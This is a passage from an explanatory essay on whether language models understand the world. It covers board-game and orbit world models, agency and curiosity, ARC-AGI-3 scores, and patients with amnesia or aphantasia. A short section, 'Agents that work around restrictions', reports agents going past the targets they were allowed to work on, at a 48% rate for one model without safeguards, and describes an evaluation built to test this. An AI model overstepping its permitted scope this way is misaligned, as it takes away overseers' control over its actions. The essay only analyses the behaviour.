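| Transformer, random weights | 0.708 | 0.843 |
| Transformer, trained on Othello | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| Mamba, random weights | 0.303 | 0.929 |
| Mamba, trained on Othello | 0.682 | 0.728 |

Learning Othello helped Mamba treat identical boards alike but didn't help the transformer do so, and it made both models worse at telling different boards apart. Vafa and colleagues found that the networks tend to group boards that allow the same next moves, which is a likely reason for these results. A network's original training had rewarded only legal moves. When they then trained it to output the whole board, it often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right set of legal moves.

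This doesn't contradict the experiments on Othello-GPT. Editing a network's internal representation of the board shows that the network uses it to choose the next move, whereas the inductive bias probe tests whether the network relies on that representation when learning something else. The difference matters in practice, because networks that scored better on the probe were also better at learning new tasks that depend on the board, such as judging which player has more discs.

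The results for planets were more striking. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planets moving around a sun. It predicted their positions almost perfectly, even in solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. To see what law the network had arrived at, they used software that searches for a formula to fit its predictions. They did this for five different samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One was

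F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

in which the force doesn't depend on distance at all. When they gave the masses and positions directly to a comparison model, the same software found the correct law every time.

The test is somewhat unfair on mass. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier star, so the network hardly needed it to predict paths. But that can't explain why three of the five formulas left out distance, which anyone could calculate from the positions in the input. The network failed by the standard of explanatory understanding because it predicted orbits very accurately without having a general law that it could apply to a closely related question.

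### Forcing illegal moves in chess

A network may also appear to have a good world model because nobody has tested it on the right cases. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 networks on lists of chess moves and searched for games that would make them break the rules. The networks with the most training data chose legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time in ordinary tests.

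The search was a game in which a program played White and the network played Black. At each turn, the program chose the legal move after which the network gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. The program won if the network made an illegal move.

The program forced every network to make illegal moves in at least some games. It succeeded in 97.2% of games against a network that had learned by ordinary next-token prediction from 10 million random games. A network trained on 16 million games between people failed in only about 38% of games, but this rose to 86% when each game began with 60 random moves. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that this network had seemed reliable because it played sensible moves, which kept the game close to positions like those in its training.

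They also found very little connection between a network's record of the board and its choice of moves. Training a network to report the board as well as the next move hardly improved its resistance to attack. When the attack was designed to confuse the board probe, most of the better-trained networks' illegal moves were illegal even on the board that the probe read from the network, so the correct information was often present when the network made the mistake.

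This may not contradict the Othello results, because the experiments examined different layers. Balogh and Jelasity probed the network's final layer, where the move is nearly determined. The Othello researchers edited earlier layers, where a board representation is more likely to affect later computation. The chess results are therefore stronger evidence that the networks' rules are unreliable than that their board representations have no effect on their moves.

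Never making an illegal move is also a very demanding standard. The networks had to follow each game from a list of moves, without seeing a board, and many people would lose track well before move 60. But some networks suddenly became unreliable when games ran longer than any in their training data, which is less like human error, since a person who knows the rules of chess doesn't forget them because a game is long.

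### Looking ahead in general language models

All these networks were trained on a single kind of data. General language models are much harder to study, and the evidence that they keep track of a described world is more limited. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg cite a 2021 study in which a language model read English descriptions of actions in a small, controlled setting. Probes of the model could identify the resulting state more accurately than chance, but far from perfectly. Li and colleagues regard this as a local world model, and suspect that general-purpose systems have nothing broader.

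There is better evidence that a general model can prepare for something several words away. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024, completes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the second line, which it ended with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the line ended in "habit". When they inserted a feature for "green", the model wrote a different line that led up to "green".

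This shows that a model trained to predict one token at a time can still choose its next words to fit a word that comes later. But the rhyme is part of the text, and the model only had to choose which word to end on. To simulate a glass falling off a table, it would have to work out each stage of the fall from the one before.

Models can do this more reliably when they produce the stages as output. Wang, Li and colleagues gave image-generating models five pictures of a moving scene, such as a bouncing ball or a pendulum, and asked what it would look like two seconds later. The predictions were generally more accurate when the models drew a picture for every half second than when they drew only the final one. Each picture was a record the model could use to work out the next. A language model that reasons step by step can use its context window in the same way.

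Words may not be the best way to work through every problem. In October 2026, Wang, Bigelow and colleagues compared written reasoning with simulation on questions about videos of liquids and bouncing balls. Google's Gemini 3 Pro either reasoned in words or used a video, generated by a separate program, of what would happen. The video raised its accuracy by 10% on questions about what a liquid would have done under different conditions. A much smaller model, Qwen3-VL-4B, gained 17% on the same questions. Written reasoning did better on questions about the properties of objects, by 27% for the bouncing balls. The gain on liquids suggests that Gemini could not already simulate them reliably.

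People have outperformed language models in most comparisons. Memery and Subr (2026), in *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces*, review tests in which models answer questions about physical events or act in simulated environments. They conclude that being good at reasoning in language does not make a model reliable at predicting physical events, and that models rarely approach human level on these tests. However, most of the tests they cite date from 2023 to 2025, and leading models have improved a great deal since then, so the results are a poor guide to how the strongest models of late 2026 would compare with people.

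### Where the claim holds

Whether language models simulate the world depends on the domain and on what "simulate" means. If it means keeping a record of the current state and using it, Othello-GPT does this for Othello, but the evidence for such records in general language models comes from narrow settings. If it means running events forward, researchers have shown that models can do this by writing or drawing each step, but not that they do it inside the network for everyday physical scenes. Gemini did better with an external simulator, which suggests that its own ability is at best uneven. Beckmann and Queloz recommend asking which mechanism handles a particular task, not what language models do as a class. Othello-GPT supports that advice because it uses a mixture of shortcuts and internal representations of the board.

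It is also possible to predict what will happen without simulating it. The formula for a falling glass gives the time of the fall without calculating each moment of it, and a language model that applied the formula correctly in unfamiliar cases could have explanatory understanding even if it simulated nothing. The network trained on orbits could predict where a planet would be next, but it lacked a consistent account of the force that keeps the planet in orbit, which is more important than a simulation.

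## Agency and motivation in people and in language models

A system could predict exactly where a falling glass will land without wanting to catch it. According to Quattrociocchi and colleagues, every language model likewise predicts without wanting anything, because its computation is "procedural rather than purposive". Whether they are right depends on what counts as having a purpose. People say that a thermostat is trying to keep a room warm and a toddler is trying to reach a biscuit, but few mean the same thing by "trying" in both cases.

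### Three grades of agency

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a system has beliefs and goals if we can reliably predict its behaviour by assuming that it has them and will act on them sensibly. On his view, it needs no special inner ingredient. For example, we can predict a chess program's next move by assuming that it aims to win, knows the position and will pick a good move. This is much easier than tracing the currents in the computer.

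Patrick Butlin, also a philosopher, has defended a more demanding standard that draws on reinforcement learning. For Butlin, an agent acts on its surroundings, gets feedback on the results, and learns to act in ways that produce better ones. Its behaviour has a purpose whether or not an observer finds it useful to say so, because the results of similar past actions led it to act as it does. The textbook by van Duijn and colleagues defines agents similarly, as systems that act, observe the effects and adapt.

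The third and highest grade of agency is acting from motives that nobody else supplied. People who say that a machine has no will of its own usually mean that it lacks such motives.

| System | Goals explain its behaviour | Learns from the results of its actions | Has motives that nobody else supplied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thermostat | Barely | No | No |
| Chess program | Yes | Some do, in training | No |
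| Infant | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the sense that nobody sets the task |
| Language model agent | Yes, if the model is capable | In training, and within the context window | Disputed |

Saying that a thermostat has a goal adds almost nothing, since the rule "switch on below 20 degrees" already predicts everything it does. Older chess programs followed rules that programmers had written, while AlphaZero learned by playing millions of games against itself, but people chose the task for both. Infants learn from the results of their actions very early. In a well-known experiment, Carolyn Rovee-Collier tied a ribbon from a baby's ankle to a mobile above the cot, and babies only two or three months old soon kicked much more, although nobody had asked them to move the mobile.

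For language models, the best evidence on Dennett's standard comes from Smolin and Wilder, who used a model's inferred degree of belief to predict its other answers. They also put the same decision to each model in three equivalent ways. A model might read that it should order a test if the chance of disease is above one third, that missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or that it can place a bet at the matching odds. When the researchers tested their formula on a way of asking or a subject area they had left out when fitting it, the predictions stayed highly accurate for the most capable models but got much worse for weaker ones. However, the researchers told the models what to aim for, so the experiment supports attributing beliefs to models more than attributing desires to them.

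Pretraining doesn't meet Butlin's standard because the next token in the training text stays the same whatever the model outputs, so the model's predictions have no effects it could learn from. Reinforcement learning does meet it, because the model's outputs determine its score and the score changes the weights. In ordinary use, an agent can adapt only through its context window, for instance by rewording a search that found nothing.

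### Curiosity in psychology and in machine learning

The psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci define intrinsic motivation as doing something for the satisfaction of doing it, and extrinsic motivation as doing it for a separate result, such as money or praise. Deci compared the two in a 1971 experiment with students and a block puzzle. Some students were paid for each solution in one session and earned nothing in the next. In every session the experimenter left the room for a few minutes, and an observer timed how long each student kept working on the puzzle when they could read magazines instead. Once the payments stopped, the students who had been paid tended to spend less of this free time on the puzzle than they had at first. Deci's measure is useful because it records what people do when nobody has asked them to do anything and they have nothing to gain.

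Ryan and Deci also describe internalisation, in which an outside motive can become a person's own. For example, a girl who practises the violin because her parents insist may come to value it and keep playing after she leaves home.

Machine-learning researchers turned curiosity into a formula for a practical reason. A reinforcement-learning agent normally gets its reward from a task, such as points in a game, and if points are rare it may never come across one. Researchers therefore add a reward that depends only on the agent's own predictions. One version rewards prediction error:

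rₜ = (sₜ₊₁ − ŝₜ₊₁)²

Here sₜ₊₁ is what the agent observes next and ŝₜ₊₁ is what it predicted. The other version, associated with Jürgen Schmidhuber and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, rewards learning progress:

rₜ = Eₜ₋ₖ − Eₜ

where Eₜ is the agent's average prediction error in a certain kind of situation at present, and Eₜ₋ₖ is what that error was k steps earlier.

The standard example of why they differ is a television showing random static. Suppose an agent can look at a blank wall, press the buttons on a music box or watch the television. The errors in the table are made up.

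| | Error on visit 1 | Error on visit 10 | Reward for prediction error on visit 10 | Reward for learning progress since visit 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blank wall | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Music box | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Television | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

An agent rewarded for prediction error will stay in front of a television showing static, because static can't be predicted and the error never falls. If the agent is instead rewarded for learning progress, meaning a reduction in its prediction error, it will choose a music box and leave once it can predict every note. In 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues put a television showing static in a simulated maze, and an agent rewarded for prediction error took far longer to learn its way to the goal. Rewarding learning progress avoids this problem, but progress is harder to calculate because the agent has to decide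 which situations are of the same kind and track its errors in each.

Children seem to behave more like the second agent. Celeste Kidd and colleagues found in 2012 that seven- and eight-month-old infants looked away sooner from sequences of events that were very predictable or very surprising. In a 2011 experiment by Claire Cook, Noah Goodman and Laura Schulz, preschoolers watched beads set off a toy and then received a pair of beads stuck together. Children who had seen only some of the earlier beads work were much more likely to pull the pair apart and try each bead separately than children who had seen every bead work and so had little to find out.

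"Intrinsic" has a narrower meaning in machine learning than in psychology. The reward is independent of the task, but a programmer wrote its formula, so a curious agent doesn't automatically reach the third grade of agency. Learning from prediction errors doesn't by itself make a language model curious either. Pretraining reduces the model's error on text that developers selected, whereas both curiosity formulas influence what the agent looks at next.

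*DeepThought* (Oliveira, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2023) proposes adding that choice. In its design, a language model is one module of a larger system, and another module is rewarded for actions that improve the system's predictions about the world. This reward is learning progress, though the paper gives no formula for it and reports no experiments.

### The case that models have no motives

Oliveira and colleagues wanted such a system because they thought that language models could not have motives on their own. They list ten features of agents and judge that models lack five: autonomy, goal-oriented behaviour, persistence, learning, and intent or purpose. A model does nothing until it receives a prompt, and it carries nothing over from one conversation to the next.

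This is a fair description of a chat model in 2023. As of late 2026, stored notes and a harness that can run for hours unattended give systems some persistence and a limited ability to learn, but their purposes still come mostly from the people who use them. Oliveira and colleagues had already objected that the goals of 2023 agents were either imposed from outside or the result of random exploration.

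A model's need for a prompt is weaker evidence against agency than it seems, because what starts behaviour is different from what directs it. An alarm clock starts many people's working day but isn't their reason for going to work, and some patients with brain damage rarely act unless someone prompts them. Observing what a system does when a request leaves several options open is more informative.

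Quattrociocchi and colleagues object for a different reason. They argue that training from human feedback "merely adjusts statistical tendencies". That description is accurate, but it doesn't settle whether a model has motives. Learning in a brain adjusts the strength of connections between neurons, and a description at that level would also leave out ambition and hunger. To find out whether a tendency works like a motive, we have to see whether it shapes behaviour consistently across different situations.

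They do offer one piece of evidence of this kind, citing research in which models consistently said it would be wrong to harass a woman to prevent a nuclear apocalypse but accepted torturing a woman for the same purpose. Someone who answered out of concern for women would object more strongly to the torture. Training seems to have produced a strong reaction to the topic of harassment without the concern for women that would make sense of it.

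A common reply to the whole case is that human motives come from outside too. People evolved to feel hunger and fear and to care what others think, and parents and teachers add many more motives, often deliberately. If external causes kept a motive from being someone's own, people would have no motives of their own. Quattrociocchi and colleagues trace many human motives to evolved concerns, so they cannot dismiss a model's motives just because training produced them.

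The reply removes one reason for denying that models have motives, but it doesn't show that they have any. A thermostat's setting also comes from outside, and that doesn't give the thermostat motives. Training also differs from upbringing. A developer chooses what to reward, usually so that the model will do what its users ask. Parents have plans for their children too, but children often don't follow them. Many human motives also help to keep a body alive, and some theorists hold that every real motive must come from that need.

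A fairer test for the third grade would be based on how a motive works now, regardless of where it came from. By this test, a motive is someone's own if it operates when nobody has set a task and sometimes overrides the tasks that people do set. A child who sits down to read a comic when she is supposed to be tidying her room has a motive of her own, whatever her genes and her parents contributed to it.

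### Whether models have stable preferences

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) tested whether models' choices follow consistent priorities. In one version, a model chose between two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on efficacy, safety, durability and how reliably patients would take it. Neither drug was better on everything. Other versions used policies and software. They tested four small models, each with and without step-by-step reasoning. They used 400 choice problems to estimate each model's priorities and another 100 to test the estimates. They varied the order of the options and ratings, and repeated every question three times.

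They summarised a model's priorities with a formula for the probability p of choosing option A:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ βᵢdᵢ

Here dᵢ is how many levels better A is than B on attribute i, βᵢ is the weight the model appears to give that attribute, and β₀ is any general bias towards the option labelled A. Suppose the weights are 1.5 for safety and 1.0 for efficacy, and β₀ is zero. If A is one level safer, B is one level more effective and they are otherwise equal, the right-hand side is 0.5, and the model should choose A about 62% of the time.

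The fitted formulas correctly predicted 80.4% of the models' choices on new problems. Freedman and Toni also asked the models which attribute had mattered most. The models named the attribute that mattered most in the formula only 61.0% of the time, though they almost never named an irrelevant one, such as the symmetry of the packaging. Freedman and Toni conclude that models behave as if they had priorities but have limited ability to report them. A model's choices are therefore better evidence of its priorities than its statements about what it values. This limitation is not unique to models, since people also often misjudge the reasons for their own choices.

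Every prompt in this experiment also stated an objective, such as the best outcome for patients after five years, so the priorities are about how to reach a goal that someone else set. Similarly, a consultant might consistently favour safety over efficacy without caring about the patients.

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues came closer to testing goals in 2025, when they asked models to choose between pairs of possible states of the world. Larger models chose more coherently, as if they ranked the outcomes on a single scale. But Freedman and Toni cite other studies in which the apparent consistency of models' values depended heavily on how researchers asked about them, and in which models' stated preferences differed substantially from the ones their choices revealed. Models have preferences in the sense that their choices follow a pattern, but these experiments cannot show whether those preferences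 would lead a model to do anything it had not been asked to do.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 tests how a player explores an unfamiliar world without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, released it in March 2026 as a set of 135 small video games. Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, and has to work out from the results what the controls do, how the objects behave and what counts as winning. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones, and the designers aimed for levels that random play would solve no more than once in 10,000 attempts.

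Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only the games that at least two people had completed. When the foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that every game met this threshold, not that everyone can solve them. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, 458 people took part.

A model's score for a level depends on how many actions it needed compared with people:

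score = (human actions / model actions)²

with a cap for levels on which the model needs fewer. If the human figure is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 scores 25%, and a model that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more. The formula rewards players who work out the rules quickly and penalises those who try everything.

At launch the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, and the other leading models scored between 0.10% and 0.40%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 7.78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in early July and 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 about two weeks later. Scores since September depend heavily on how the model connects to the game.

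| Model | Month (2026) | Standard set-up | Highest listed score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The November figures for the standard set-up come from two posts by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. That set-up keeps only the notes the model selects between moves. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a different set-up, which also preserved its earlier reasoning and compressed long histories. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra also needed a special set-up for its perfect score.

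Memory therefore accounts for a good part of the improvement. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had passed the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels once it could keep its reasoning between moves. Its low official score was due to limits on what it could remember as well as to how it explored.

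Better reasoning matters too. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the ARC Prize team attributed Opus 5's lead to stronger logical reasoning, which let it explore and plan more independently. GPT-6 Astra kept compact notes on object positions, the rules it had found and its unfinished plans. With the harness that preserved its reasoning, it used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96.0% of levels. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation had expected people to keep an advantage on this measure even after models could finish the games.

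### How people and models explore

Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) studied why players choose particular actions, which scores don't show. For *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, they paid people to play the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games while thinking aloud. They compared 144 completed games by 64 people with 119 successful runs by models, which worked inside one of three harnesses and left written records of their reasoning. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, sorted the actions by purpose, and the researchers checked samples of its work.

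The table covers actions that served at least partly to gain information.

| Reason for the action | People | Models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exploring something unfamiliar without a hypothesis | 40.6% | 10.7% |
| Testing a hypothesis | 49.2% | 49.0% |
| Investigating an unexpected result | 9.8% | 4.8% |
| A combination of these | 0.1% | 35.5% |

One participant, for example, didn't know what some new purple objects were and clicked on them. Another suspected that drawing a yellow pattern caused teleportation, so they drew it and checked where the character ended up.

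The last row casts doubt on whether the first row shows that people are more curious. If all of the models' combined actions included some exploration without a hypothesis, their total would be 46.2%, slightly above the figure for people. The harnesses may also have influenced the results, since the designers of one built it around testing hypotheses. A person muttering "let's see what this does" also leaves a different kind of record from a model that writes out its reasoning before each move.

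On average, people recognised a rule about 91 actions after it first took effect, compared with 24 for the models. Liu and colleagues had told participants that detailed commentary mattered more than speed, which may explain part of the gap. The public games are also easier than the private ones used for official scores, and harness builders can study the public games in advance. When the foundation tested an early harness on Claude Opus 4.6, the model's score rose from 0.0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0.0% on another game.

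In an earlier experiment, described in *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, Lan Pan, Hanbo Xie and Robert Wilson (2025) had models play a game in which combining elements such as fire and water produces new ones. Most of the models discovered fewer elements than people did, though OpenAI's o1 discovered more. The weaker models mainly chose combinations whose results were uncertain. People did this too, but they also favoured elements likely to be useful in later combinations.

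### What exploration shows about motives

The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), names goal-setting as one of the abilities the games test, and says that players must decide what to aim for based partly on their "own intrinsic drive". But the prompt for every model included the sentence "Your goal is to win." The models therefore didn't have to find a reason to play, though they still had the difficult task of working out what counted as winning in each game.

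The human players also had external reasons to play. The foundation paid its testers $115 for a 90-minute session and another $5 for each game they completed, and Liu and colleagues told their paid participants to try to win. Many of the players may have enjoyed the games, but the experiments didn't measure whether they would have played without the money, which is what Deci's experiment was designed to test.

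A program can explore as a curious player might without being curious. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes a program that maps every screen it has reached and every action it has tried, then heads for untried actions, starting with the most visually prominent objects. It needed no training, and on the preview games available in December 2025, it did much better than the leading language models of the time.

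The results bear on the argument that understanding requires motives. GPT-6 Astra worked out unfamiliar rules and used them to reach goals that it first had to identify, which is good evidence of functional understanding in these games. It did so for a purpose someone else had given it. If it has no motives of its own, functional understanding doesn't require them, at least in small worlds with fixed rules and definite endings. If it does have motives of its own, the argument from difference still fails, because models don't lack them.

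A test of motives would have to leave out the goal. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025), Stefan Szeider ran agents in a continuous loop with a lasting memory and no assigned task. In 18 runs with six leading models, the agents took up their own projects, experimented on themselves or wrote about their own nature. Some models did the same kind of thing in every run. The setup resembles the few minutes that Deci's students spent alone with the puzzle, and the results show that a model with no task doesn't necessarily stop or act at random. But the harness kept calling the model, so the agents could hardly produce nothing, and a model trained on many stories about artificial minds might well write about its own nature if it had to write something. Unlike the students, who could have read a magazine instead of working on the puzzle, the agents gave up nothing to do what they did.

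### Agents that work around restrictions

In 2026, developers reported several cases in which agents worked around a restriction when they should have stopped, behavior that can look like determination. OpenAI based a test on one such incident, giving models a difficult or impossible task and checking whether they went beyond the target they had permission to work on. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time when it ran without the usual safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

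Such persistence can cause serious harm, but it is weak evidence that a model has motives of its own. The agents were usually pursuing a task someone had given them. Reinforcement learning rewards finished tasks, so if it doesn't also penalise overstepping, it will tend to produce a model that oversteps. A chess program persists in much the same way when its opponent blocks one route to checkmate and it looks for another. The fall from 48% to 0% suggests that developers can change the habit from one model to the next, but that alone doesn't rule out a motive, since training can change people's motives too.

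Stronger evidence would be an agent that repeatedly gave up some success at its assigned task to pursue something else, and pursued the same thing across many unrelated tasks. Researchers would also have to show that training had not directly rewarded that behaviour and that nothing in the prompt suggested it. The child who reads a comic instead of tidying her room meets most of these conditions in her everyday behaviour.

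## People who lack one of these capacities and still understand

If understanding requires episodic memory, mental imagery or motives, people who lack the required capacity should fail to understand. For each capacity, there are people who seem to lack it because of brain damage or natural variation, and psychologists have studied some of them for decades. A person is a counterexample only if they lack the capacity and still understand, and most disputes about these people concern one of those two conditions.

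### Adults who lost their past

K.C., the patient who could not tell Tulving what he might do the next day, was about 30 when he had a motorcycle accident in 1981. According to *Memory as Social Glue*, he lost nearly all of his hippocampus on both sides and had damage to several other brain regions. He could no longer re-experience events from any part of his life. Yet he still knew most of the facts he had learned before the accident, including facts about himself, and his intelligence, language and working memory were intact.

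People with amnesia can also apply what they know to new tasks. *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus* (Duff, Covington and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which four amnesic adults had to tell a partner how to arrange cards showing abstract figures. The patients invented names for the figures, such as "siesta man" for one that looked like a person lying against a tree. Over repeated rounds, they got faster and used fewer words at the same rate as healthy people, and six months later they remembered the names equally well. But amnesic patients learned little when their partners chose the names, probably because those names seemed arbitrary to them.

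Understanding other people might depend more directly on episodic memory. One old idea is that we work out what others think and feel by recalling what we thought and felt in similar situations. If that is the only way, people who lose their episodic memories should find others baffling.

In 2007 Shayna Rosenbaum, Tulving and colleagues tested this with K.C. and another patient, M.L., who had lost most personal memories in a cycling accident. They used tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out other people's mental states. Some tests involved false beliefs. Suppose Anna puts a glass in the cupboard and leaves the room, and her brother then moves it to the sink. To say that Anna will look for it in the cupboard, a person has to keep track of what she believes as well as where the glass is. In other tests, the patients had to recognise deception or sarcasm, or judge someone's state of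 mind from a photograph of their eyes.

York University's *People with severe memory loss still sensitive to others* (2007) reports that both patients did as well as 14 healthy people on every measure. Rosenbaum concluded that people can take another person's perspective without first recalling their own experiences, and suggested that the patients relied on general knowledge about people. A study of two patients could easily miss a small deficit, but if understanding other minds required episodic memory, the patients should have failed these tests outright.

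Tulving pointed out that the results left open whether people need episodic memory to develop this ability. K.C. and M.L. had years of remembered experience before their accidents. To answer Tulving's question, researchers needed people who had never had normal episodic memory.

### Children who grow up with amnesia

In 1997, Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three people who had suffered brain damage early in life, one at birth, one by the age of 4 and one at 9. Scans showed that each patient's hippocampi were between 43% and 61% of the normal size. Duff and colleagues write that researchers had expected such early damage to the hippocampus to cause widespread intellectual problems. All three patients had severe amnesia for everyday events, but they attended mainstream schools, and their language, literacy and factual knowledge were low average to average.

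Later work confirmed the pattern, now called developmental amnesia, in a larger group. *Semantic memory in developmental amnesia* (Elward and Vargha-Khadem, 2018) summarises results from 18 patients. On scales where the population average is 100, their mean IQ was 95 but their mean memory score was 61, a score that about 99% of people would exceed. Matched controls averaged 108 for memory. The patients' working memory, literacy and numeracy did not differ significantly from the controls', and they scored very highly on tests of what words mean and which things belong together.

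The best-known of these patients is Jon, whose amnesia results from a lack of oxygen around birth. *Impaired spatial and non-spatial configural learning in patients with hippocampal pathology* gives his verbal IQ as 108. On one visit to the researchers' laboratory, Jon had to climb 171 steps because the lift at the underground station was broken. When he arrived, he told them he had taken the lift. When they asked how he knew, he replied, "I always take the lift!" He had learned what usually happens on this journey but could not recall what had happened that day.

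Jon learns facts slowly. In one study, healthy people needed three attempts to recall a set of new facts reliably, while Jon recalled only half of them after six. But twelve weeks after the first session, he recalled 17% of the facts from that session and 33% of those from a second one, compared with 20% and 41% for the controls. The gap was small because the controls had forgotten more, perhaps having relied at first on their memories of the lesson. Jon's general knowledge before the study was slightly better than that of eight university students.

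Duff and colleagues doubt that semantic memory is ever fully normal after damage to the hippocampus. They cite an experiment in which the amnesic patient H.M. tried to learn eight rare words, such as "quotidian". He learned none of them, and the researchers estimated that he would have needed 335 attempts, compared with an average of 7.3 for controls. Even familiar words seem to mean less to people who become amnesic as adults. In one study, such patients listed about half as many features as other people for everyday things such as a shirt. A patient with developmental amnesia listed as many features as controls, but fewer about an object's surroundings, such as the fact that a squid lives in the ocean.

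These findings are good evidence that the hippocampus contributes to semantic memory, but much weaker evidence that semantic memory requires episodic memory. The hippocampus may link a squid with the ocean much as it links a person with a place in a remembered event. Damage to it would then impair both kinds of memory even if neither depended on the other. And someone who can list only half the usual features of a shirt still understands what a shirt is.

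Tulving's question about other minds also has a partial answer. H.C., a young woman with developmental amnesia, had hippocampi about half the normal size because of damage shortly after birth. When researchers tested her, she had finished mainstream high school and was engaged to be married. Her performance on standard tests of theory of mind was indistinguishable from that of healthy women. In one test, she had to spot tactless remarks, explain why the speaker should not have made them and say how the other person might feel. She got the maximum score of 30, while the controls averaged 25.3.

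Most of these tests are about strangers or fictional characters. *Imagining Other People's Experiences in a Person with Impaired Episodic Memory* (Rabin, Carson and colleagues, 2013) therefore asked H.C. and 18 healthy women to imagine what people in photographs were thinking and feeling. Some photographs showed the participant's own friends and relatives at events she had not attended, and others showed strangers. H.C. did as well as the controls with strangers. With people she knew, about half of the details she gave merely described the photograph, compared with 12.5% for the controls. She said things like "she looks really happy", while a control suggested that two people "were probably afraid but they are trying to look cool".

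This suggests that episodic memory helps us understand particular people, because we can recall their past behaviour. It is one patient's result, though, and the instructions may have affected it. Rabin and colleagues had told everyone not to draw on past experiences, and H.C. may have thought this also ruled out using facts she knew about her friends.

### Thinking without mental pictures

Aphantasia, the inability to deliberately form visual images in the mind, affects an estimated 1% to 5% of people. Most of them have never had mental images, and many don't seem to have been held back by it. *Living and learning with a blind mind’s eye*, a study of college students with aphantasia, quotes the nineteenth-century scientist Francis Galton, who found that "scientific men as a class have feeble powers of visual representation". Galton's observation was loose, but it suggests that explaining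 things doesn't require vivid mental images.

Better evidence comes from mental rotation, which psychologists once treated as the clearest sign of picture-like images. *A Systematic Review of Aphantasia* reports that people with aphantasia are at least as accurate at this task as other people, but often slower. They may use a different method. Many say they solve imagery tasks in words, and one patient described relying on a sense of space and movement.

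People are often wrong about how they solve a problem, so their response times are also useful. *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory* describes MX, a man who suddenly found he could no longer picture his wife's face. He was as accurate at mental rotation as ten men of similar age and occupation. These men generally took longer the further apart the two objects were turned, as people usually do. MX's times rose between 0 and 40 degrees and then stayed almost the same up to 160 degrees. He said he compared the angles between the objects, which would take about as long however far apart they were turned.

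MX's flat response times show that a person can solve the problem accurately without appearing to rotate anything. People with aphantasia might have mental pictures without being conscious of them, as McCarty and Morales acknowledge, and MX's results don't rule this out for everyone with the condition. But unconscious pictures explain his results poorly, because turning a picture further should take longer whether or not he is aware of it.

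The systematic review found that people with aphantasia describe imagined and future events in less detail and tend to remember their own lives less well. *Real-world implications of aphantasia* found that they recall less than other eyewitnesses but are no less accurate. Imagery seems to supply detail that other ways of thinking leave out.

### When thought and action need a prompt

The French neurologist Dominique Laplane and colleagues described patients who did almost nothing on their own initiative. Most had damage on both sides of the brain to the basal ganglia, deep structures that help to select and start actions. The condition is known as auto-activation deficit, or loss of psychic self-activation. According to *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation*, patients rarely move or speak spontaneously, lose interest in things they used to enjoy, and may report that their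 minds are empty. Someone else can temporarily reverse this by prompting them.

A hypothetical patient might sit beside a glass of water all afternoon without drinking or thinking about anything in particular. The patient might still answer correctly when asked what would happen if the glass fell, and then fall silent. The condition often comes with problems in planning and self-control, which could affect such answers. De Witte, Engelborghs and colleagues (2008), in *Disrupted Auto-Activation, Dysexecutive and Confabulating Syndrome*, describe a stroke patient who had these problems and also made up false memories. But some patients have no cognitive impairment at all, and their cases are the relevant ones here.

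Those patients show that someone can understand without starting their own thoughts. That undermines one reason for denying that language models understand, namely that they do nothing until prompted. It is much less clear whether the patients also lack motives. *Cognitive, Emotional, and Auto-Activation Dimensions of Apathy in Parkinson's Disease* describes one theory, in which the damage weakens a signal that helps the brain select a thought or action. The patient would still react emotionally to a situation, but the prospect of a reward would no longer lead to action.

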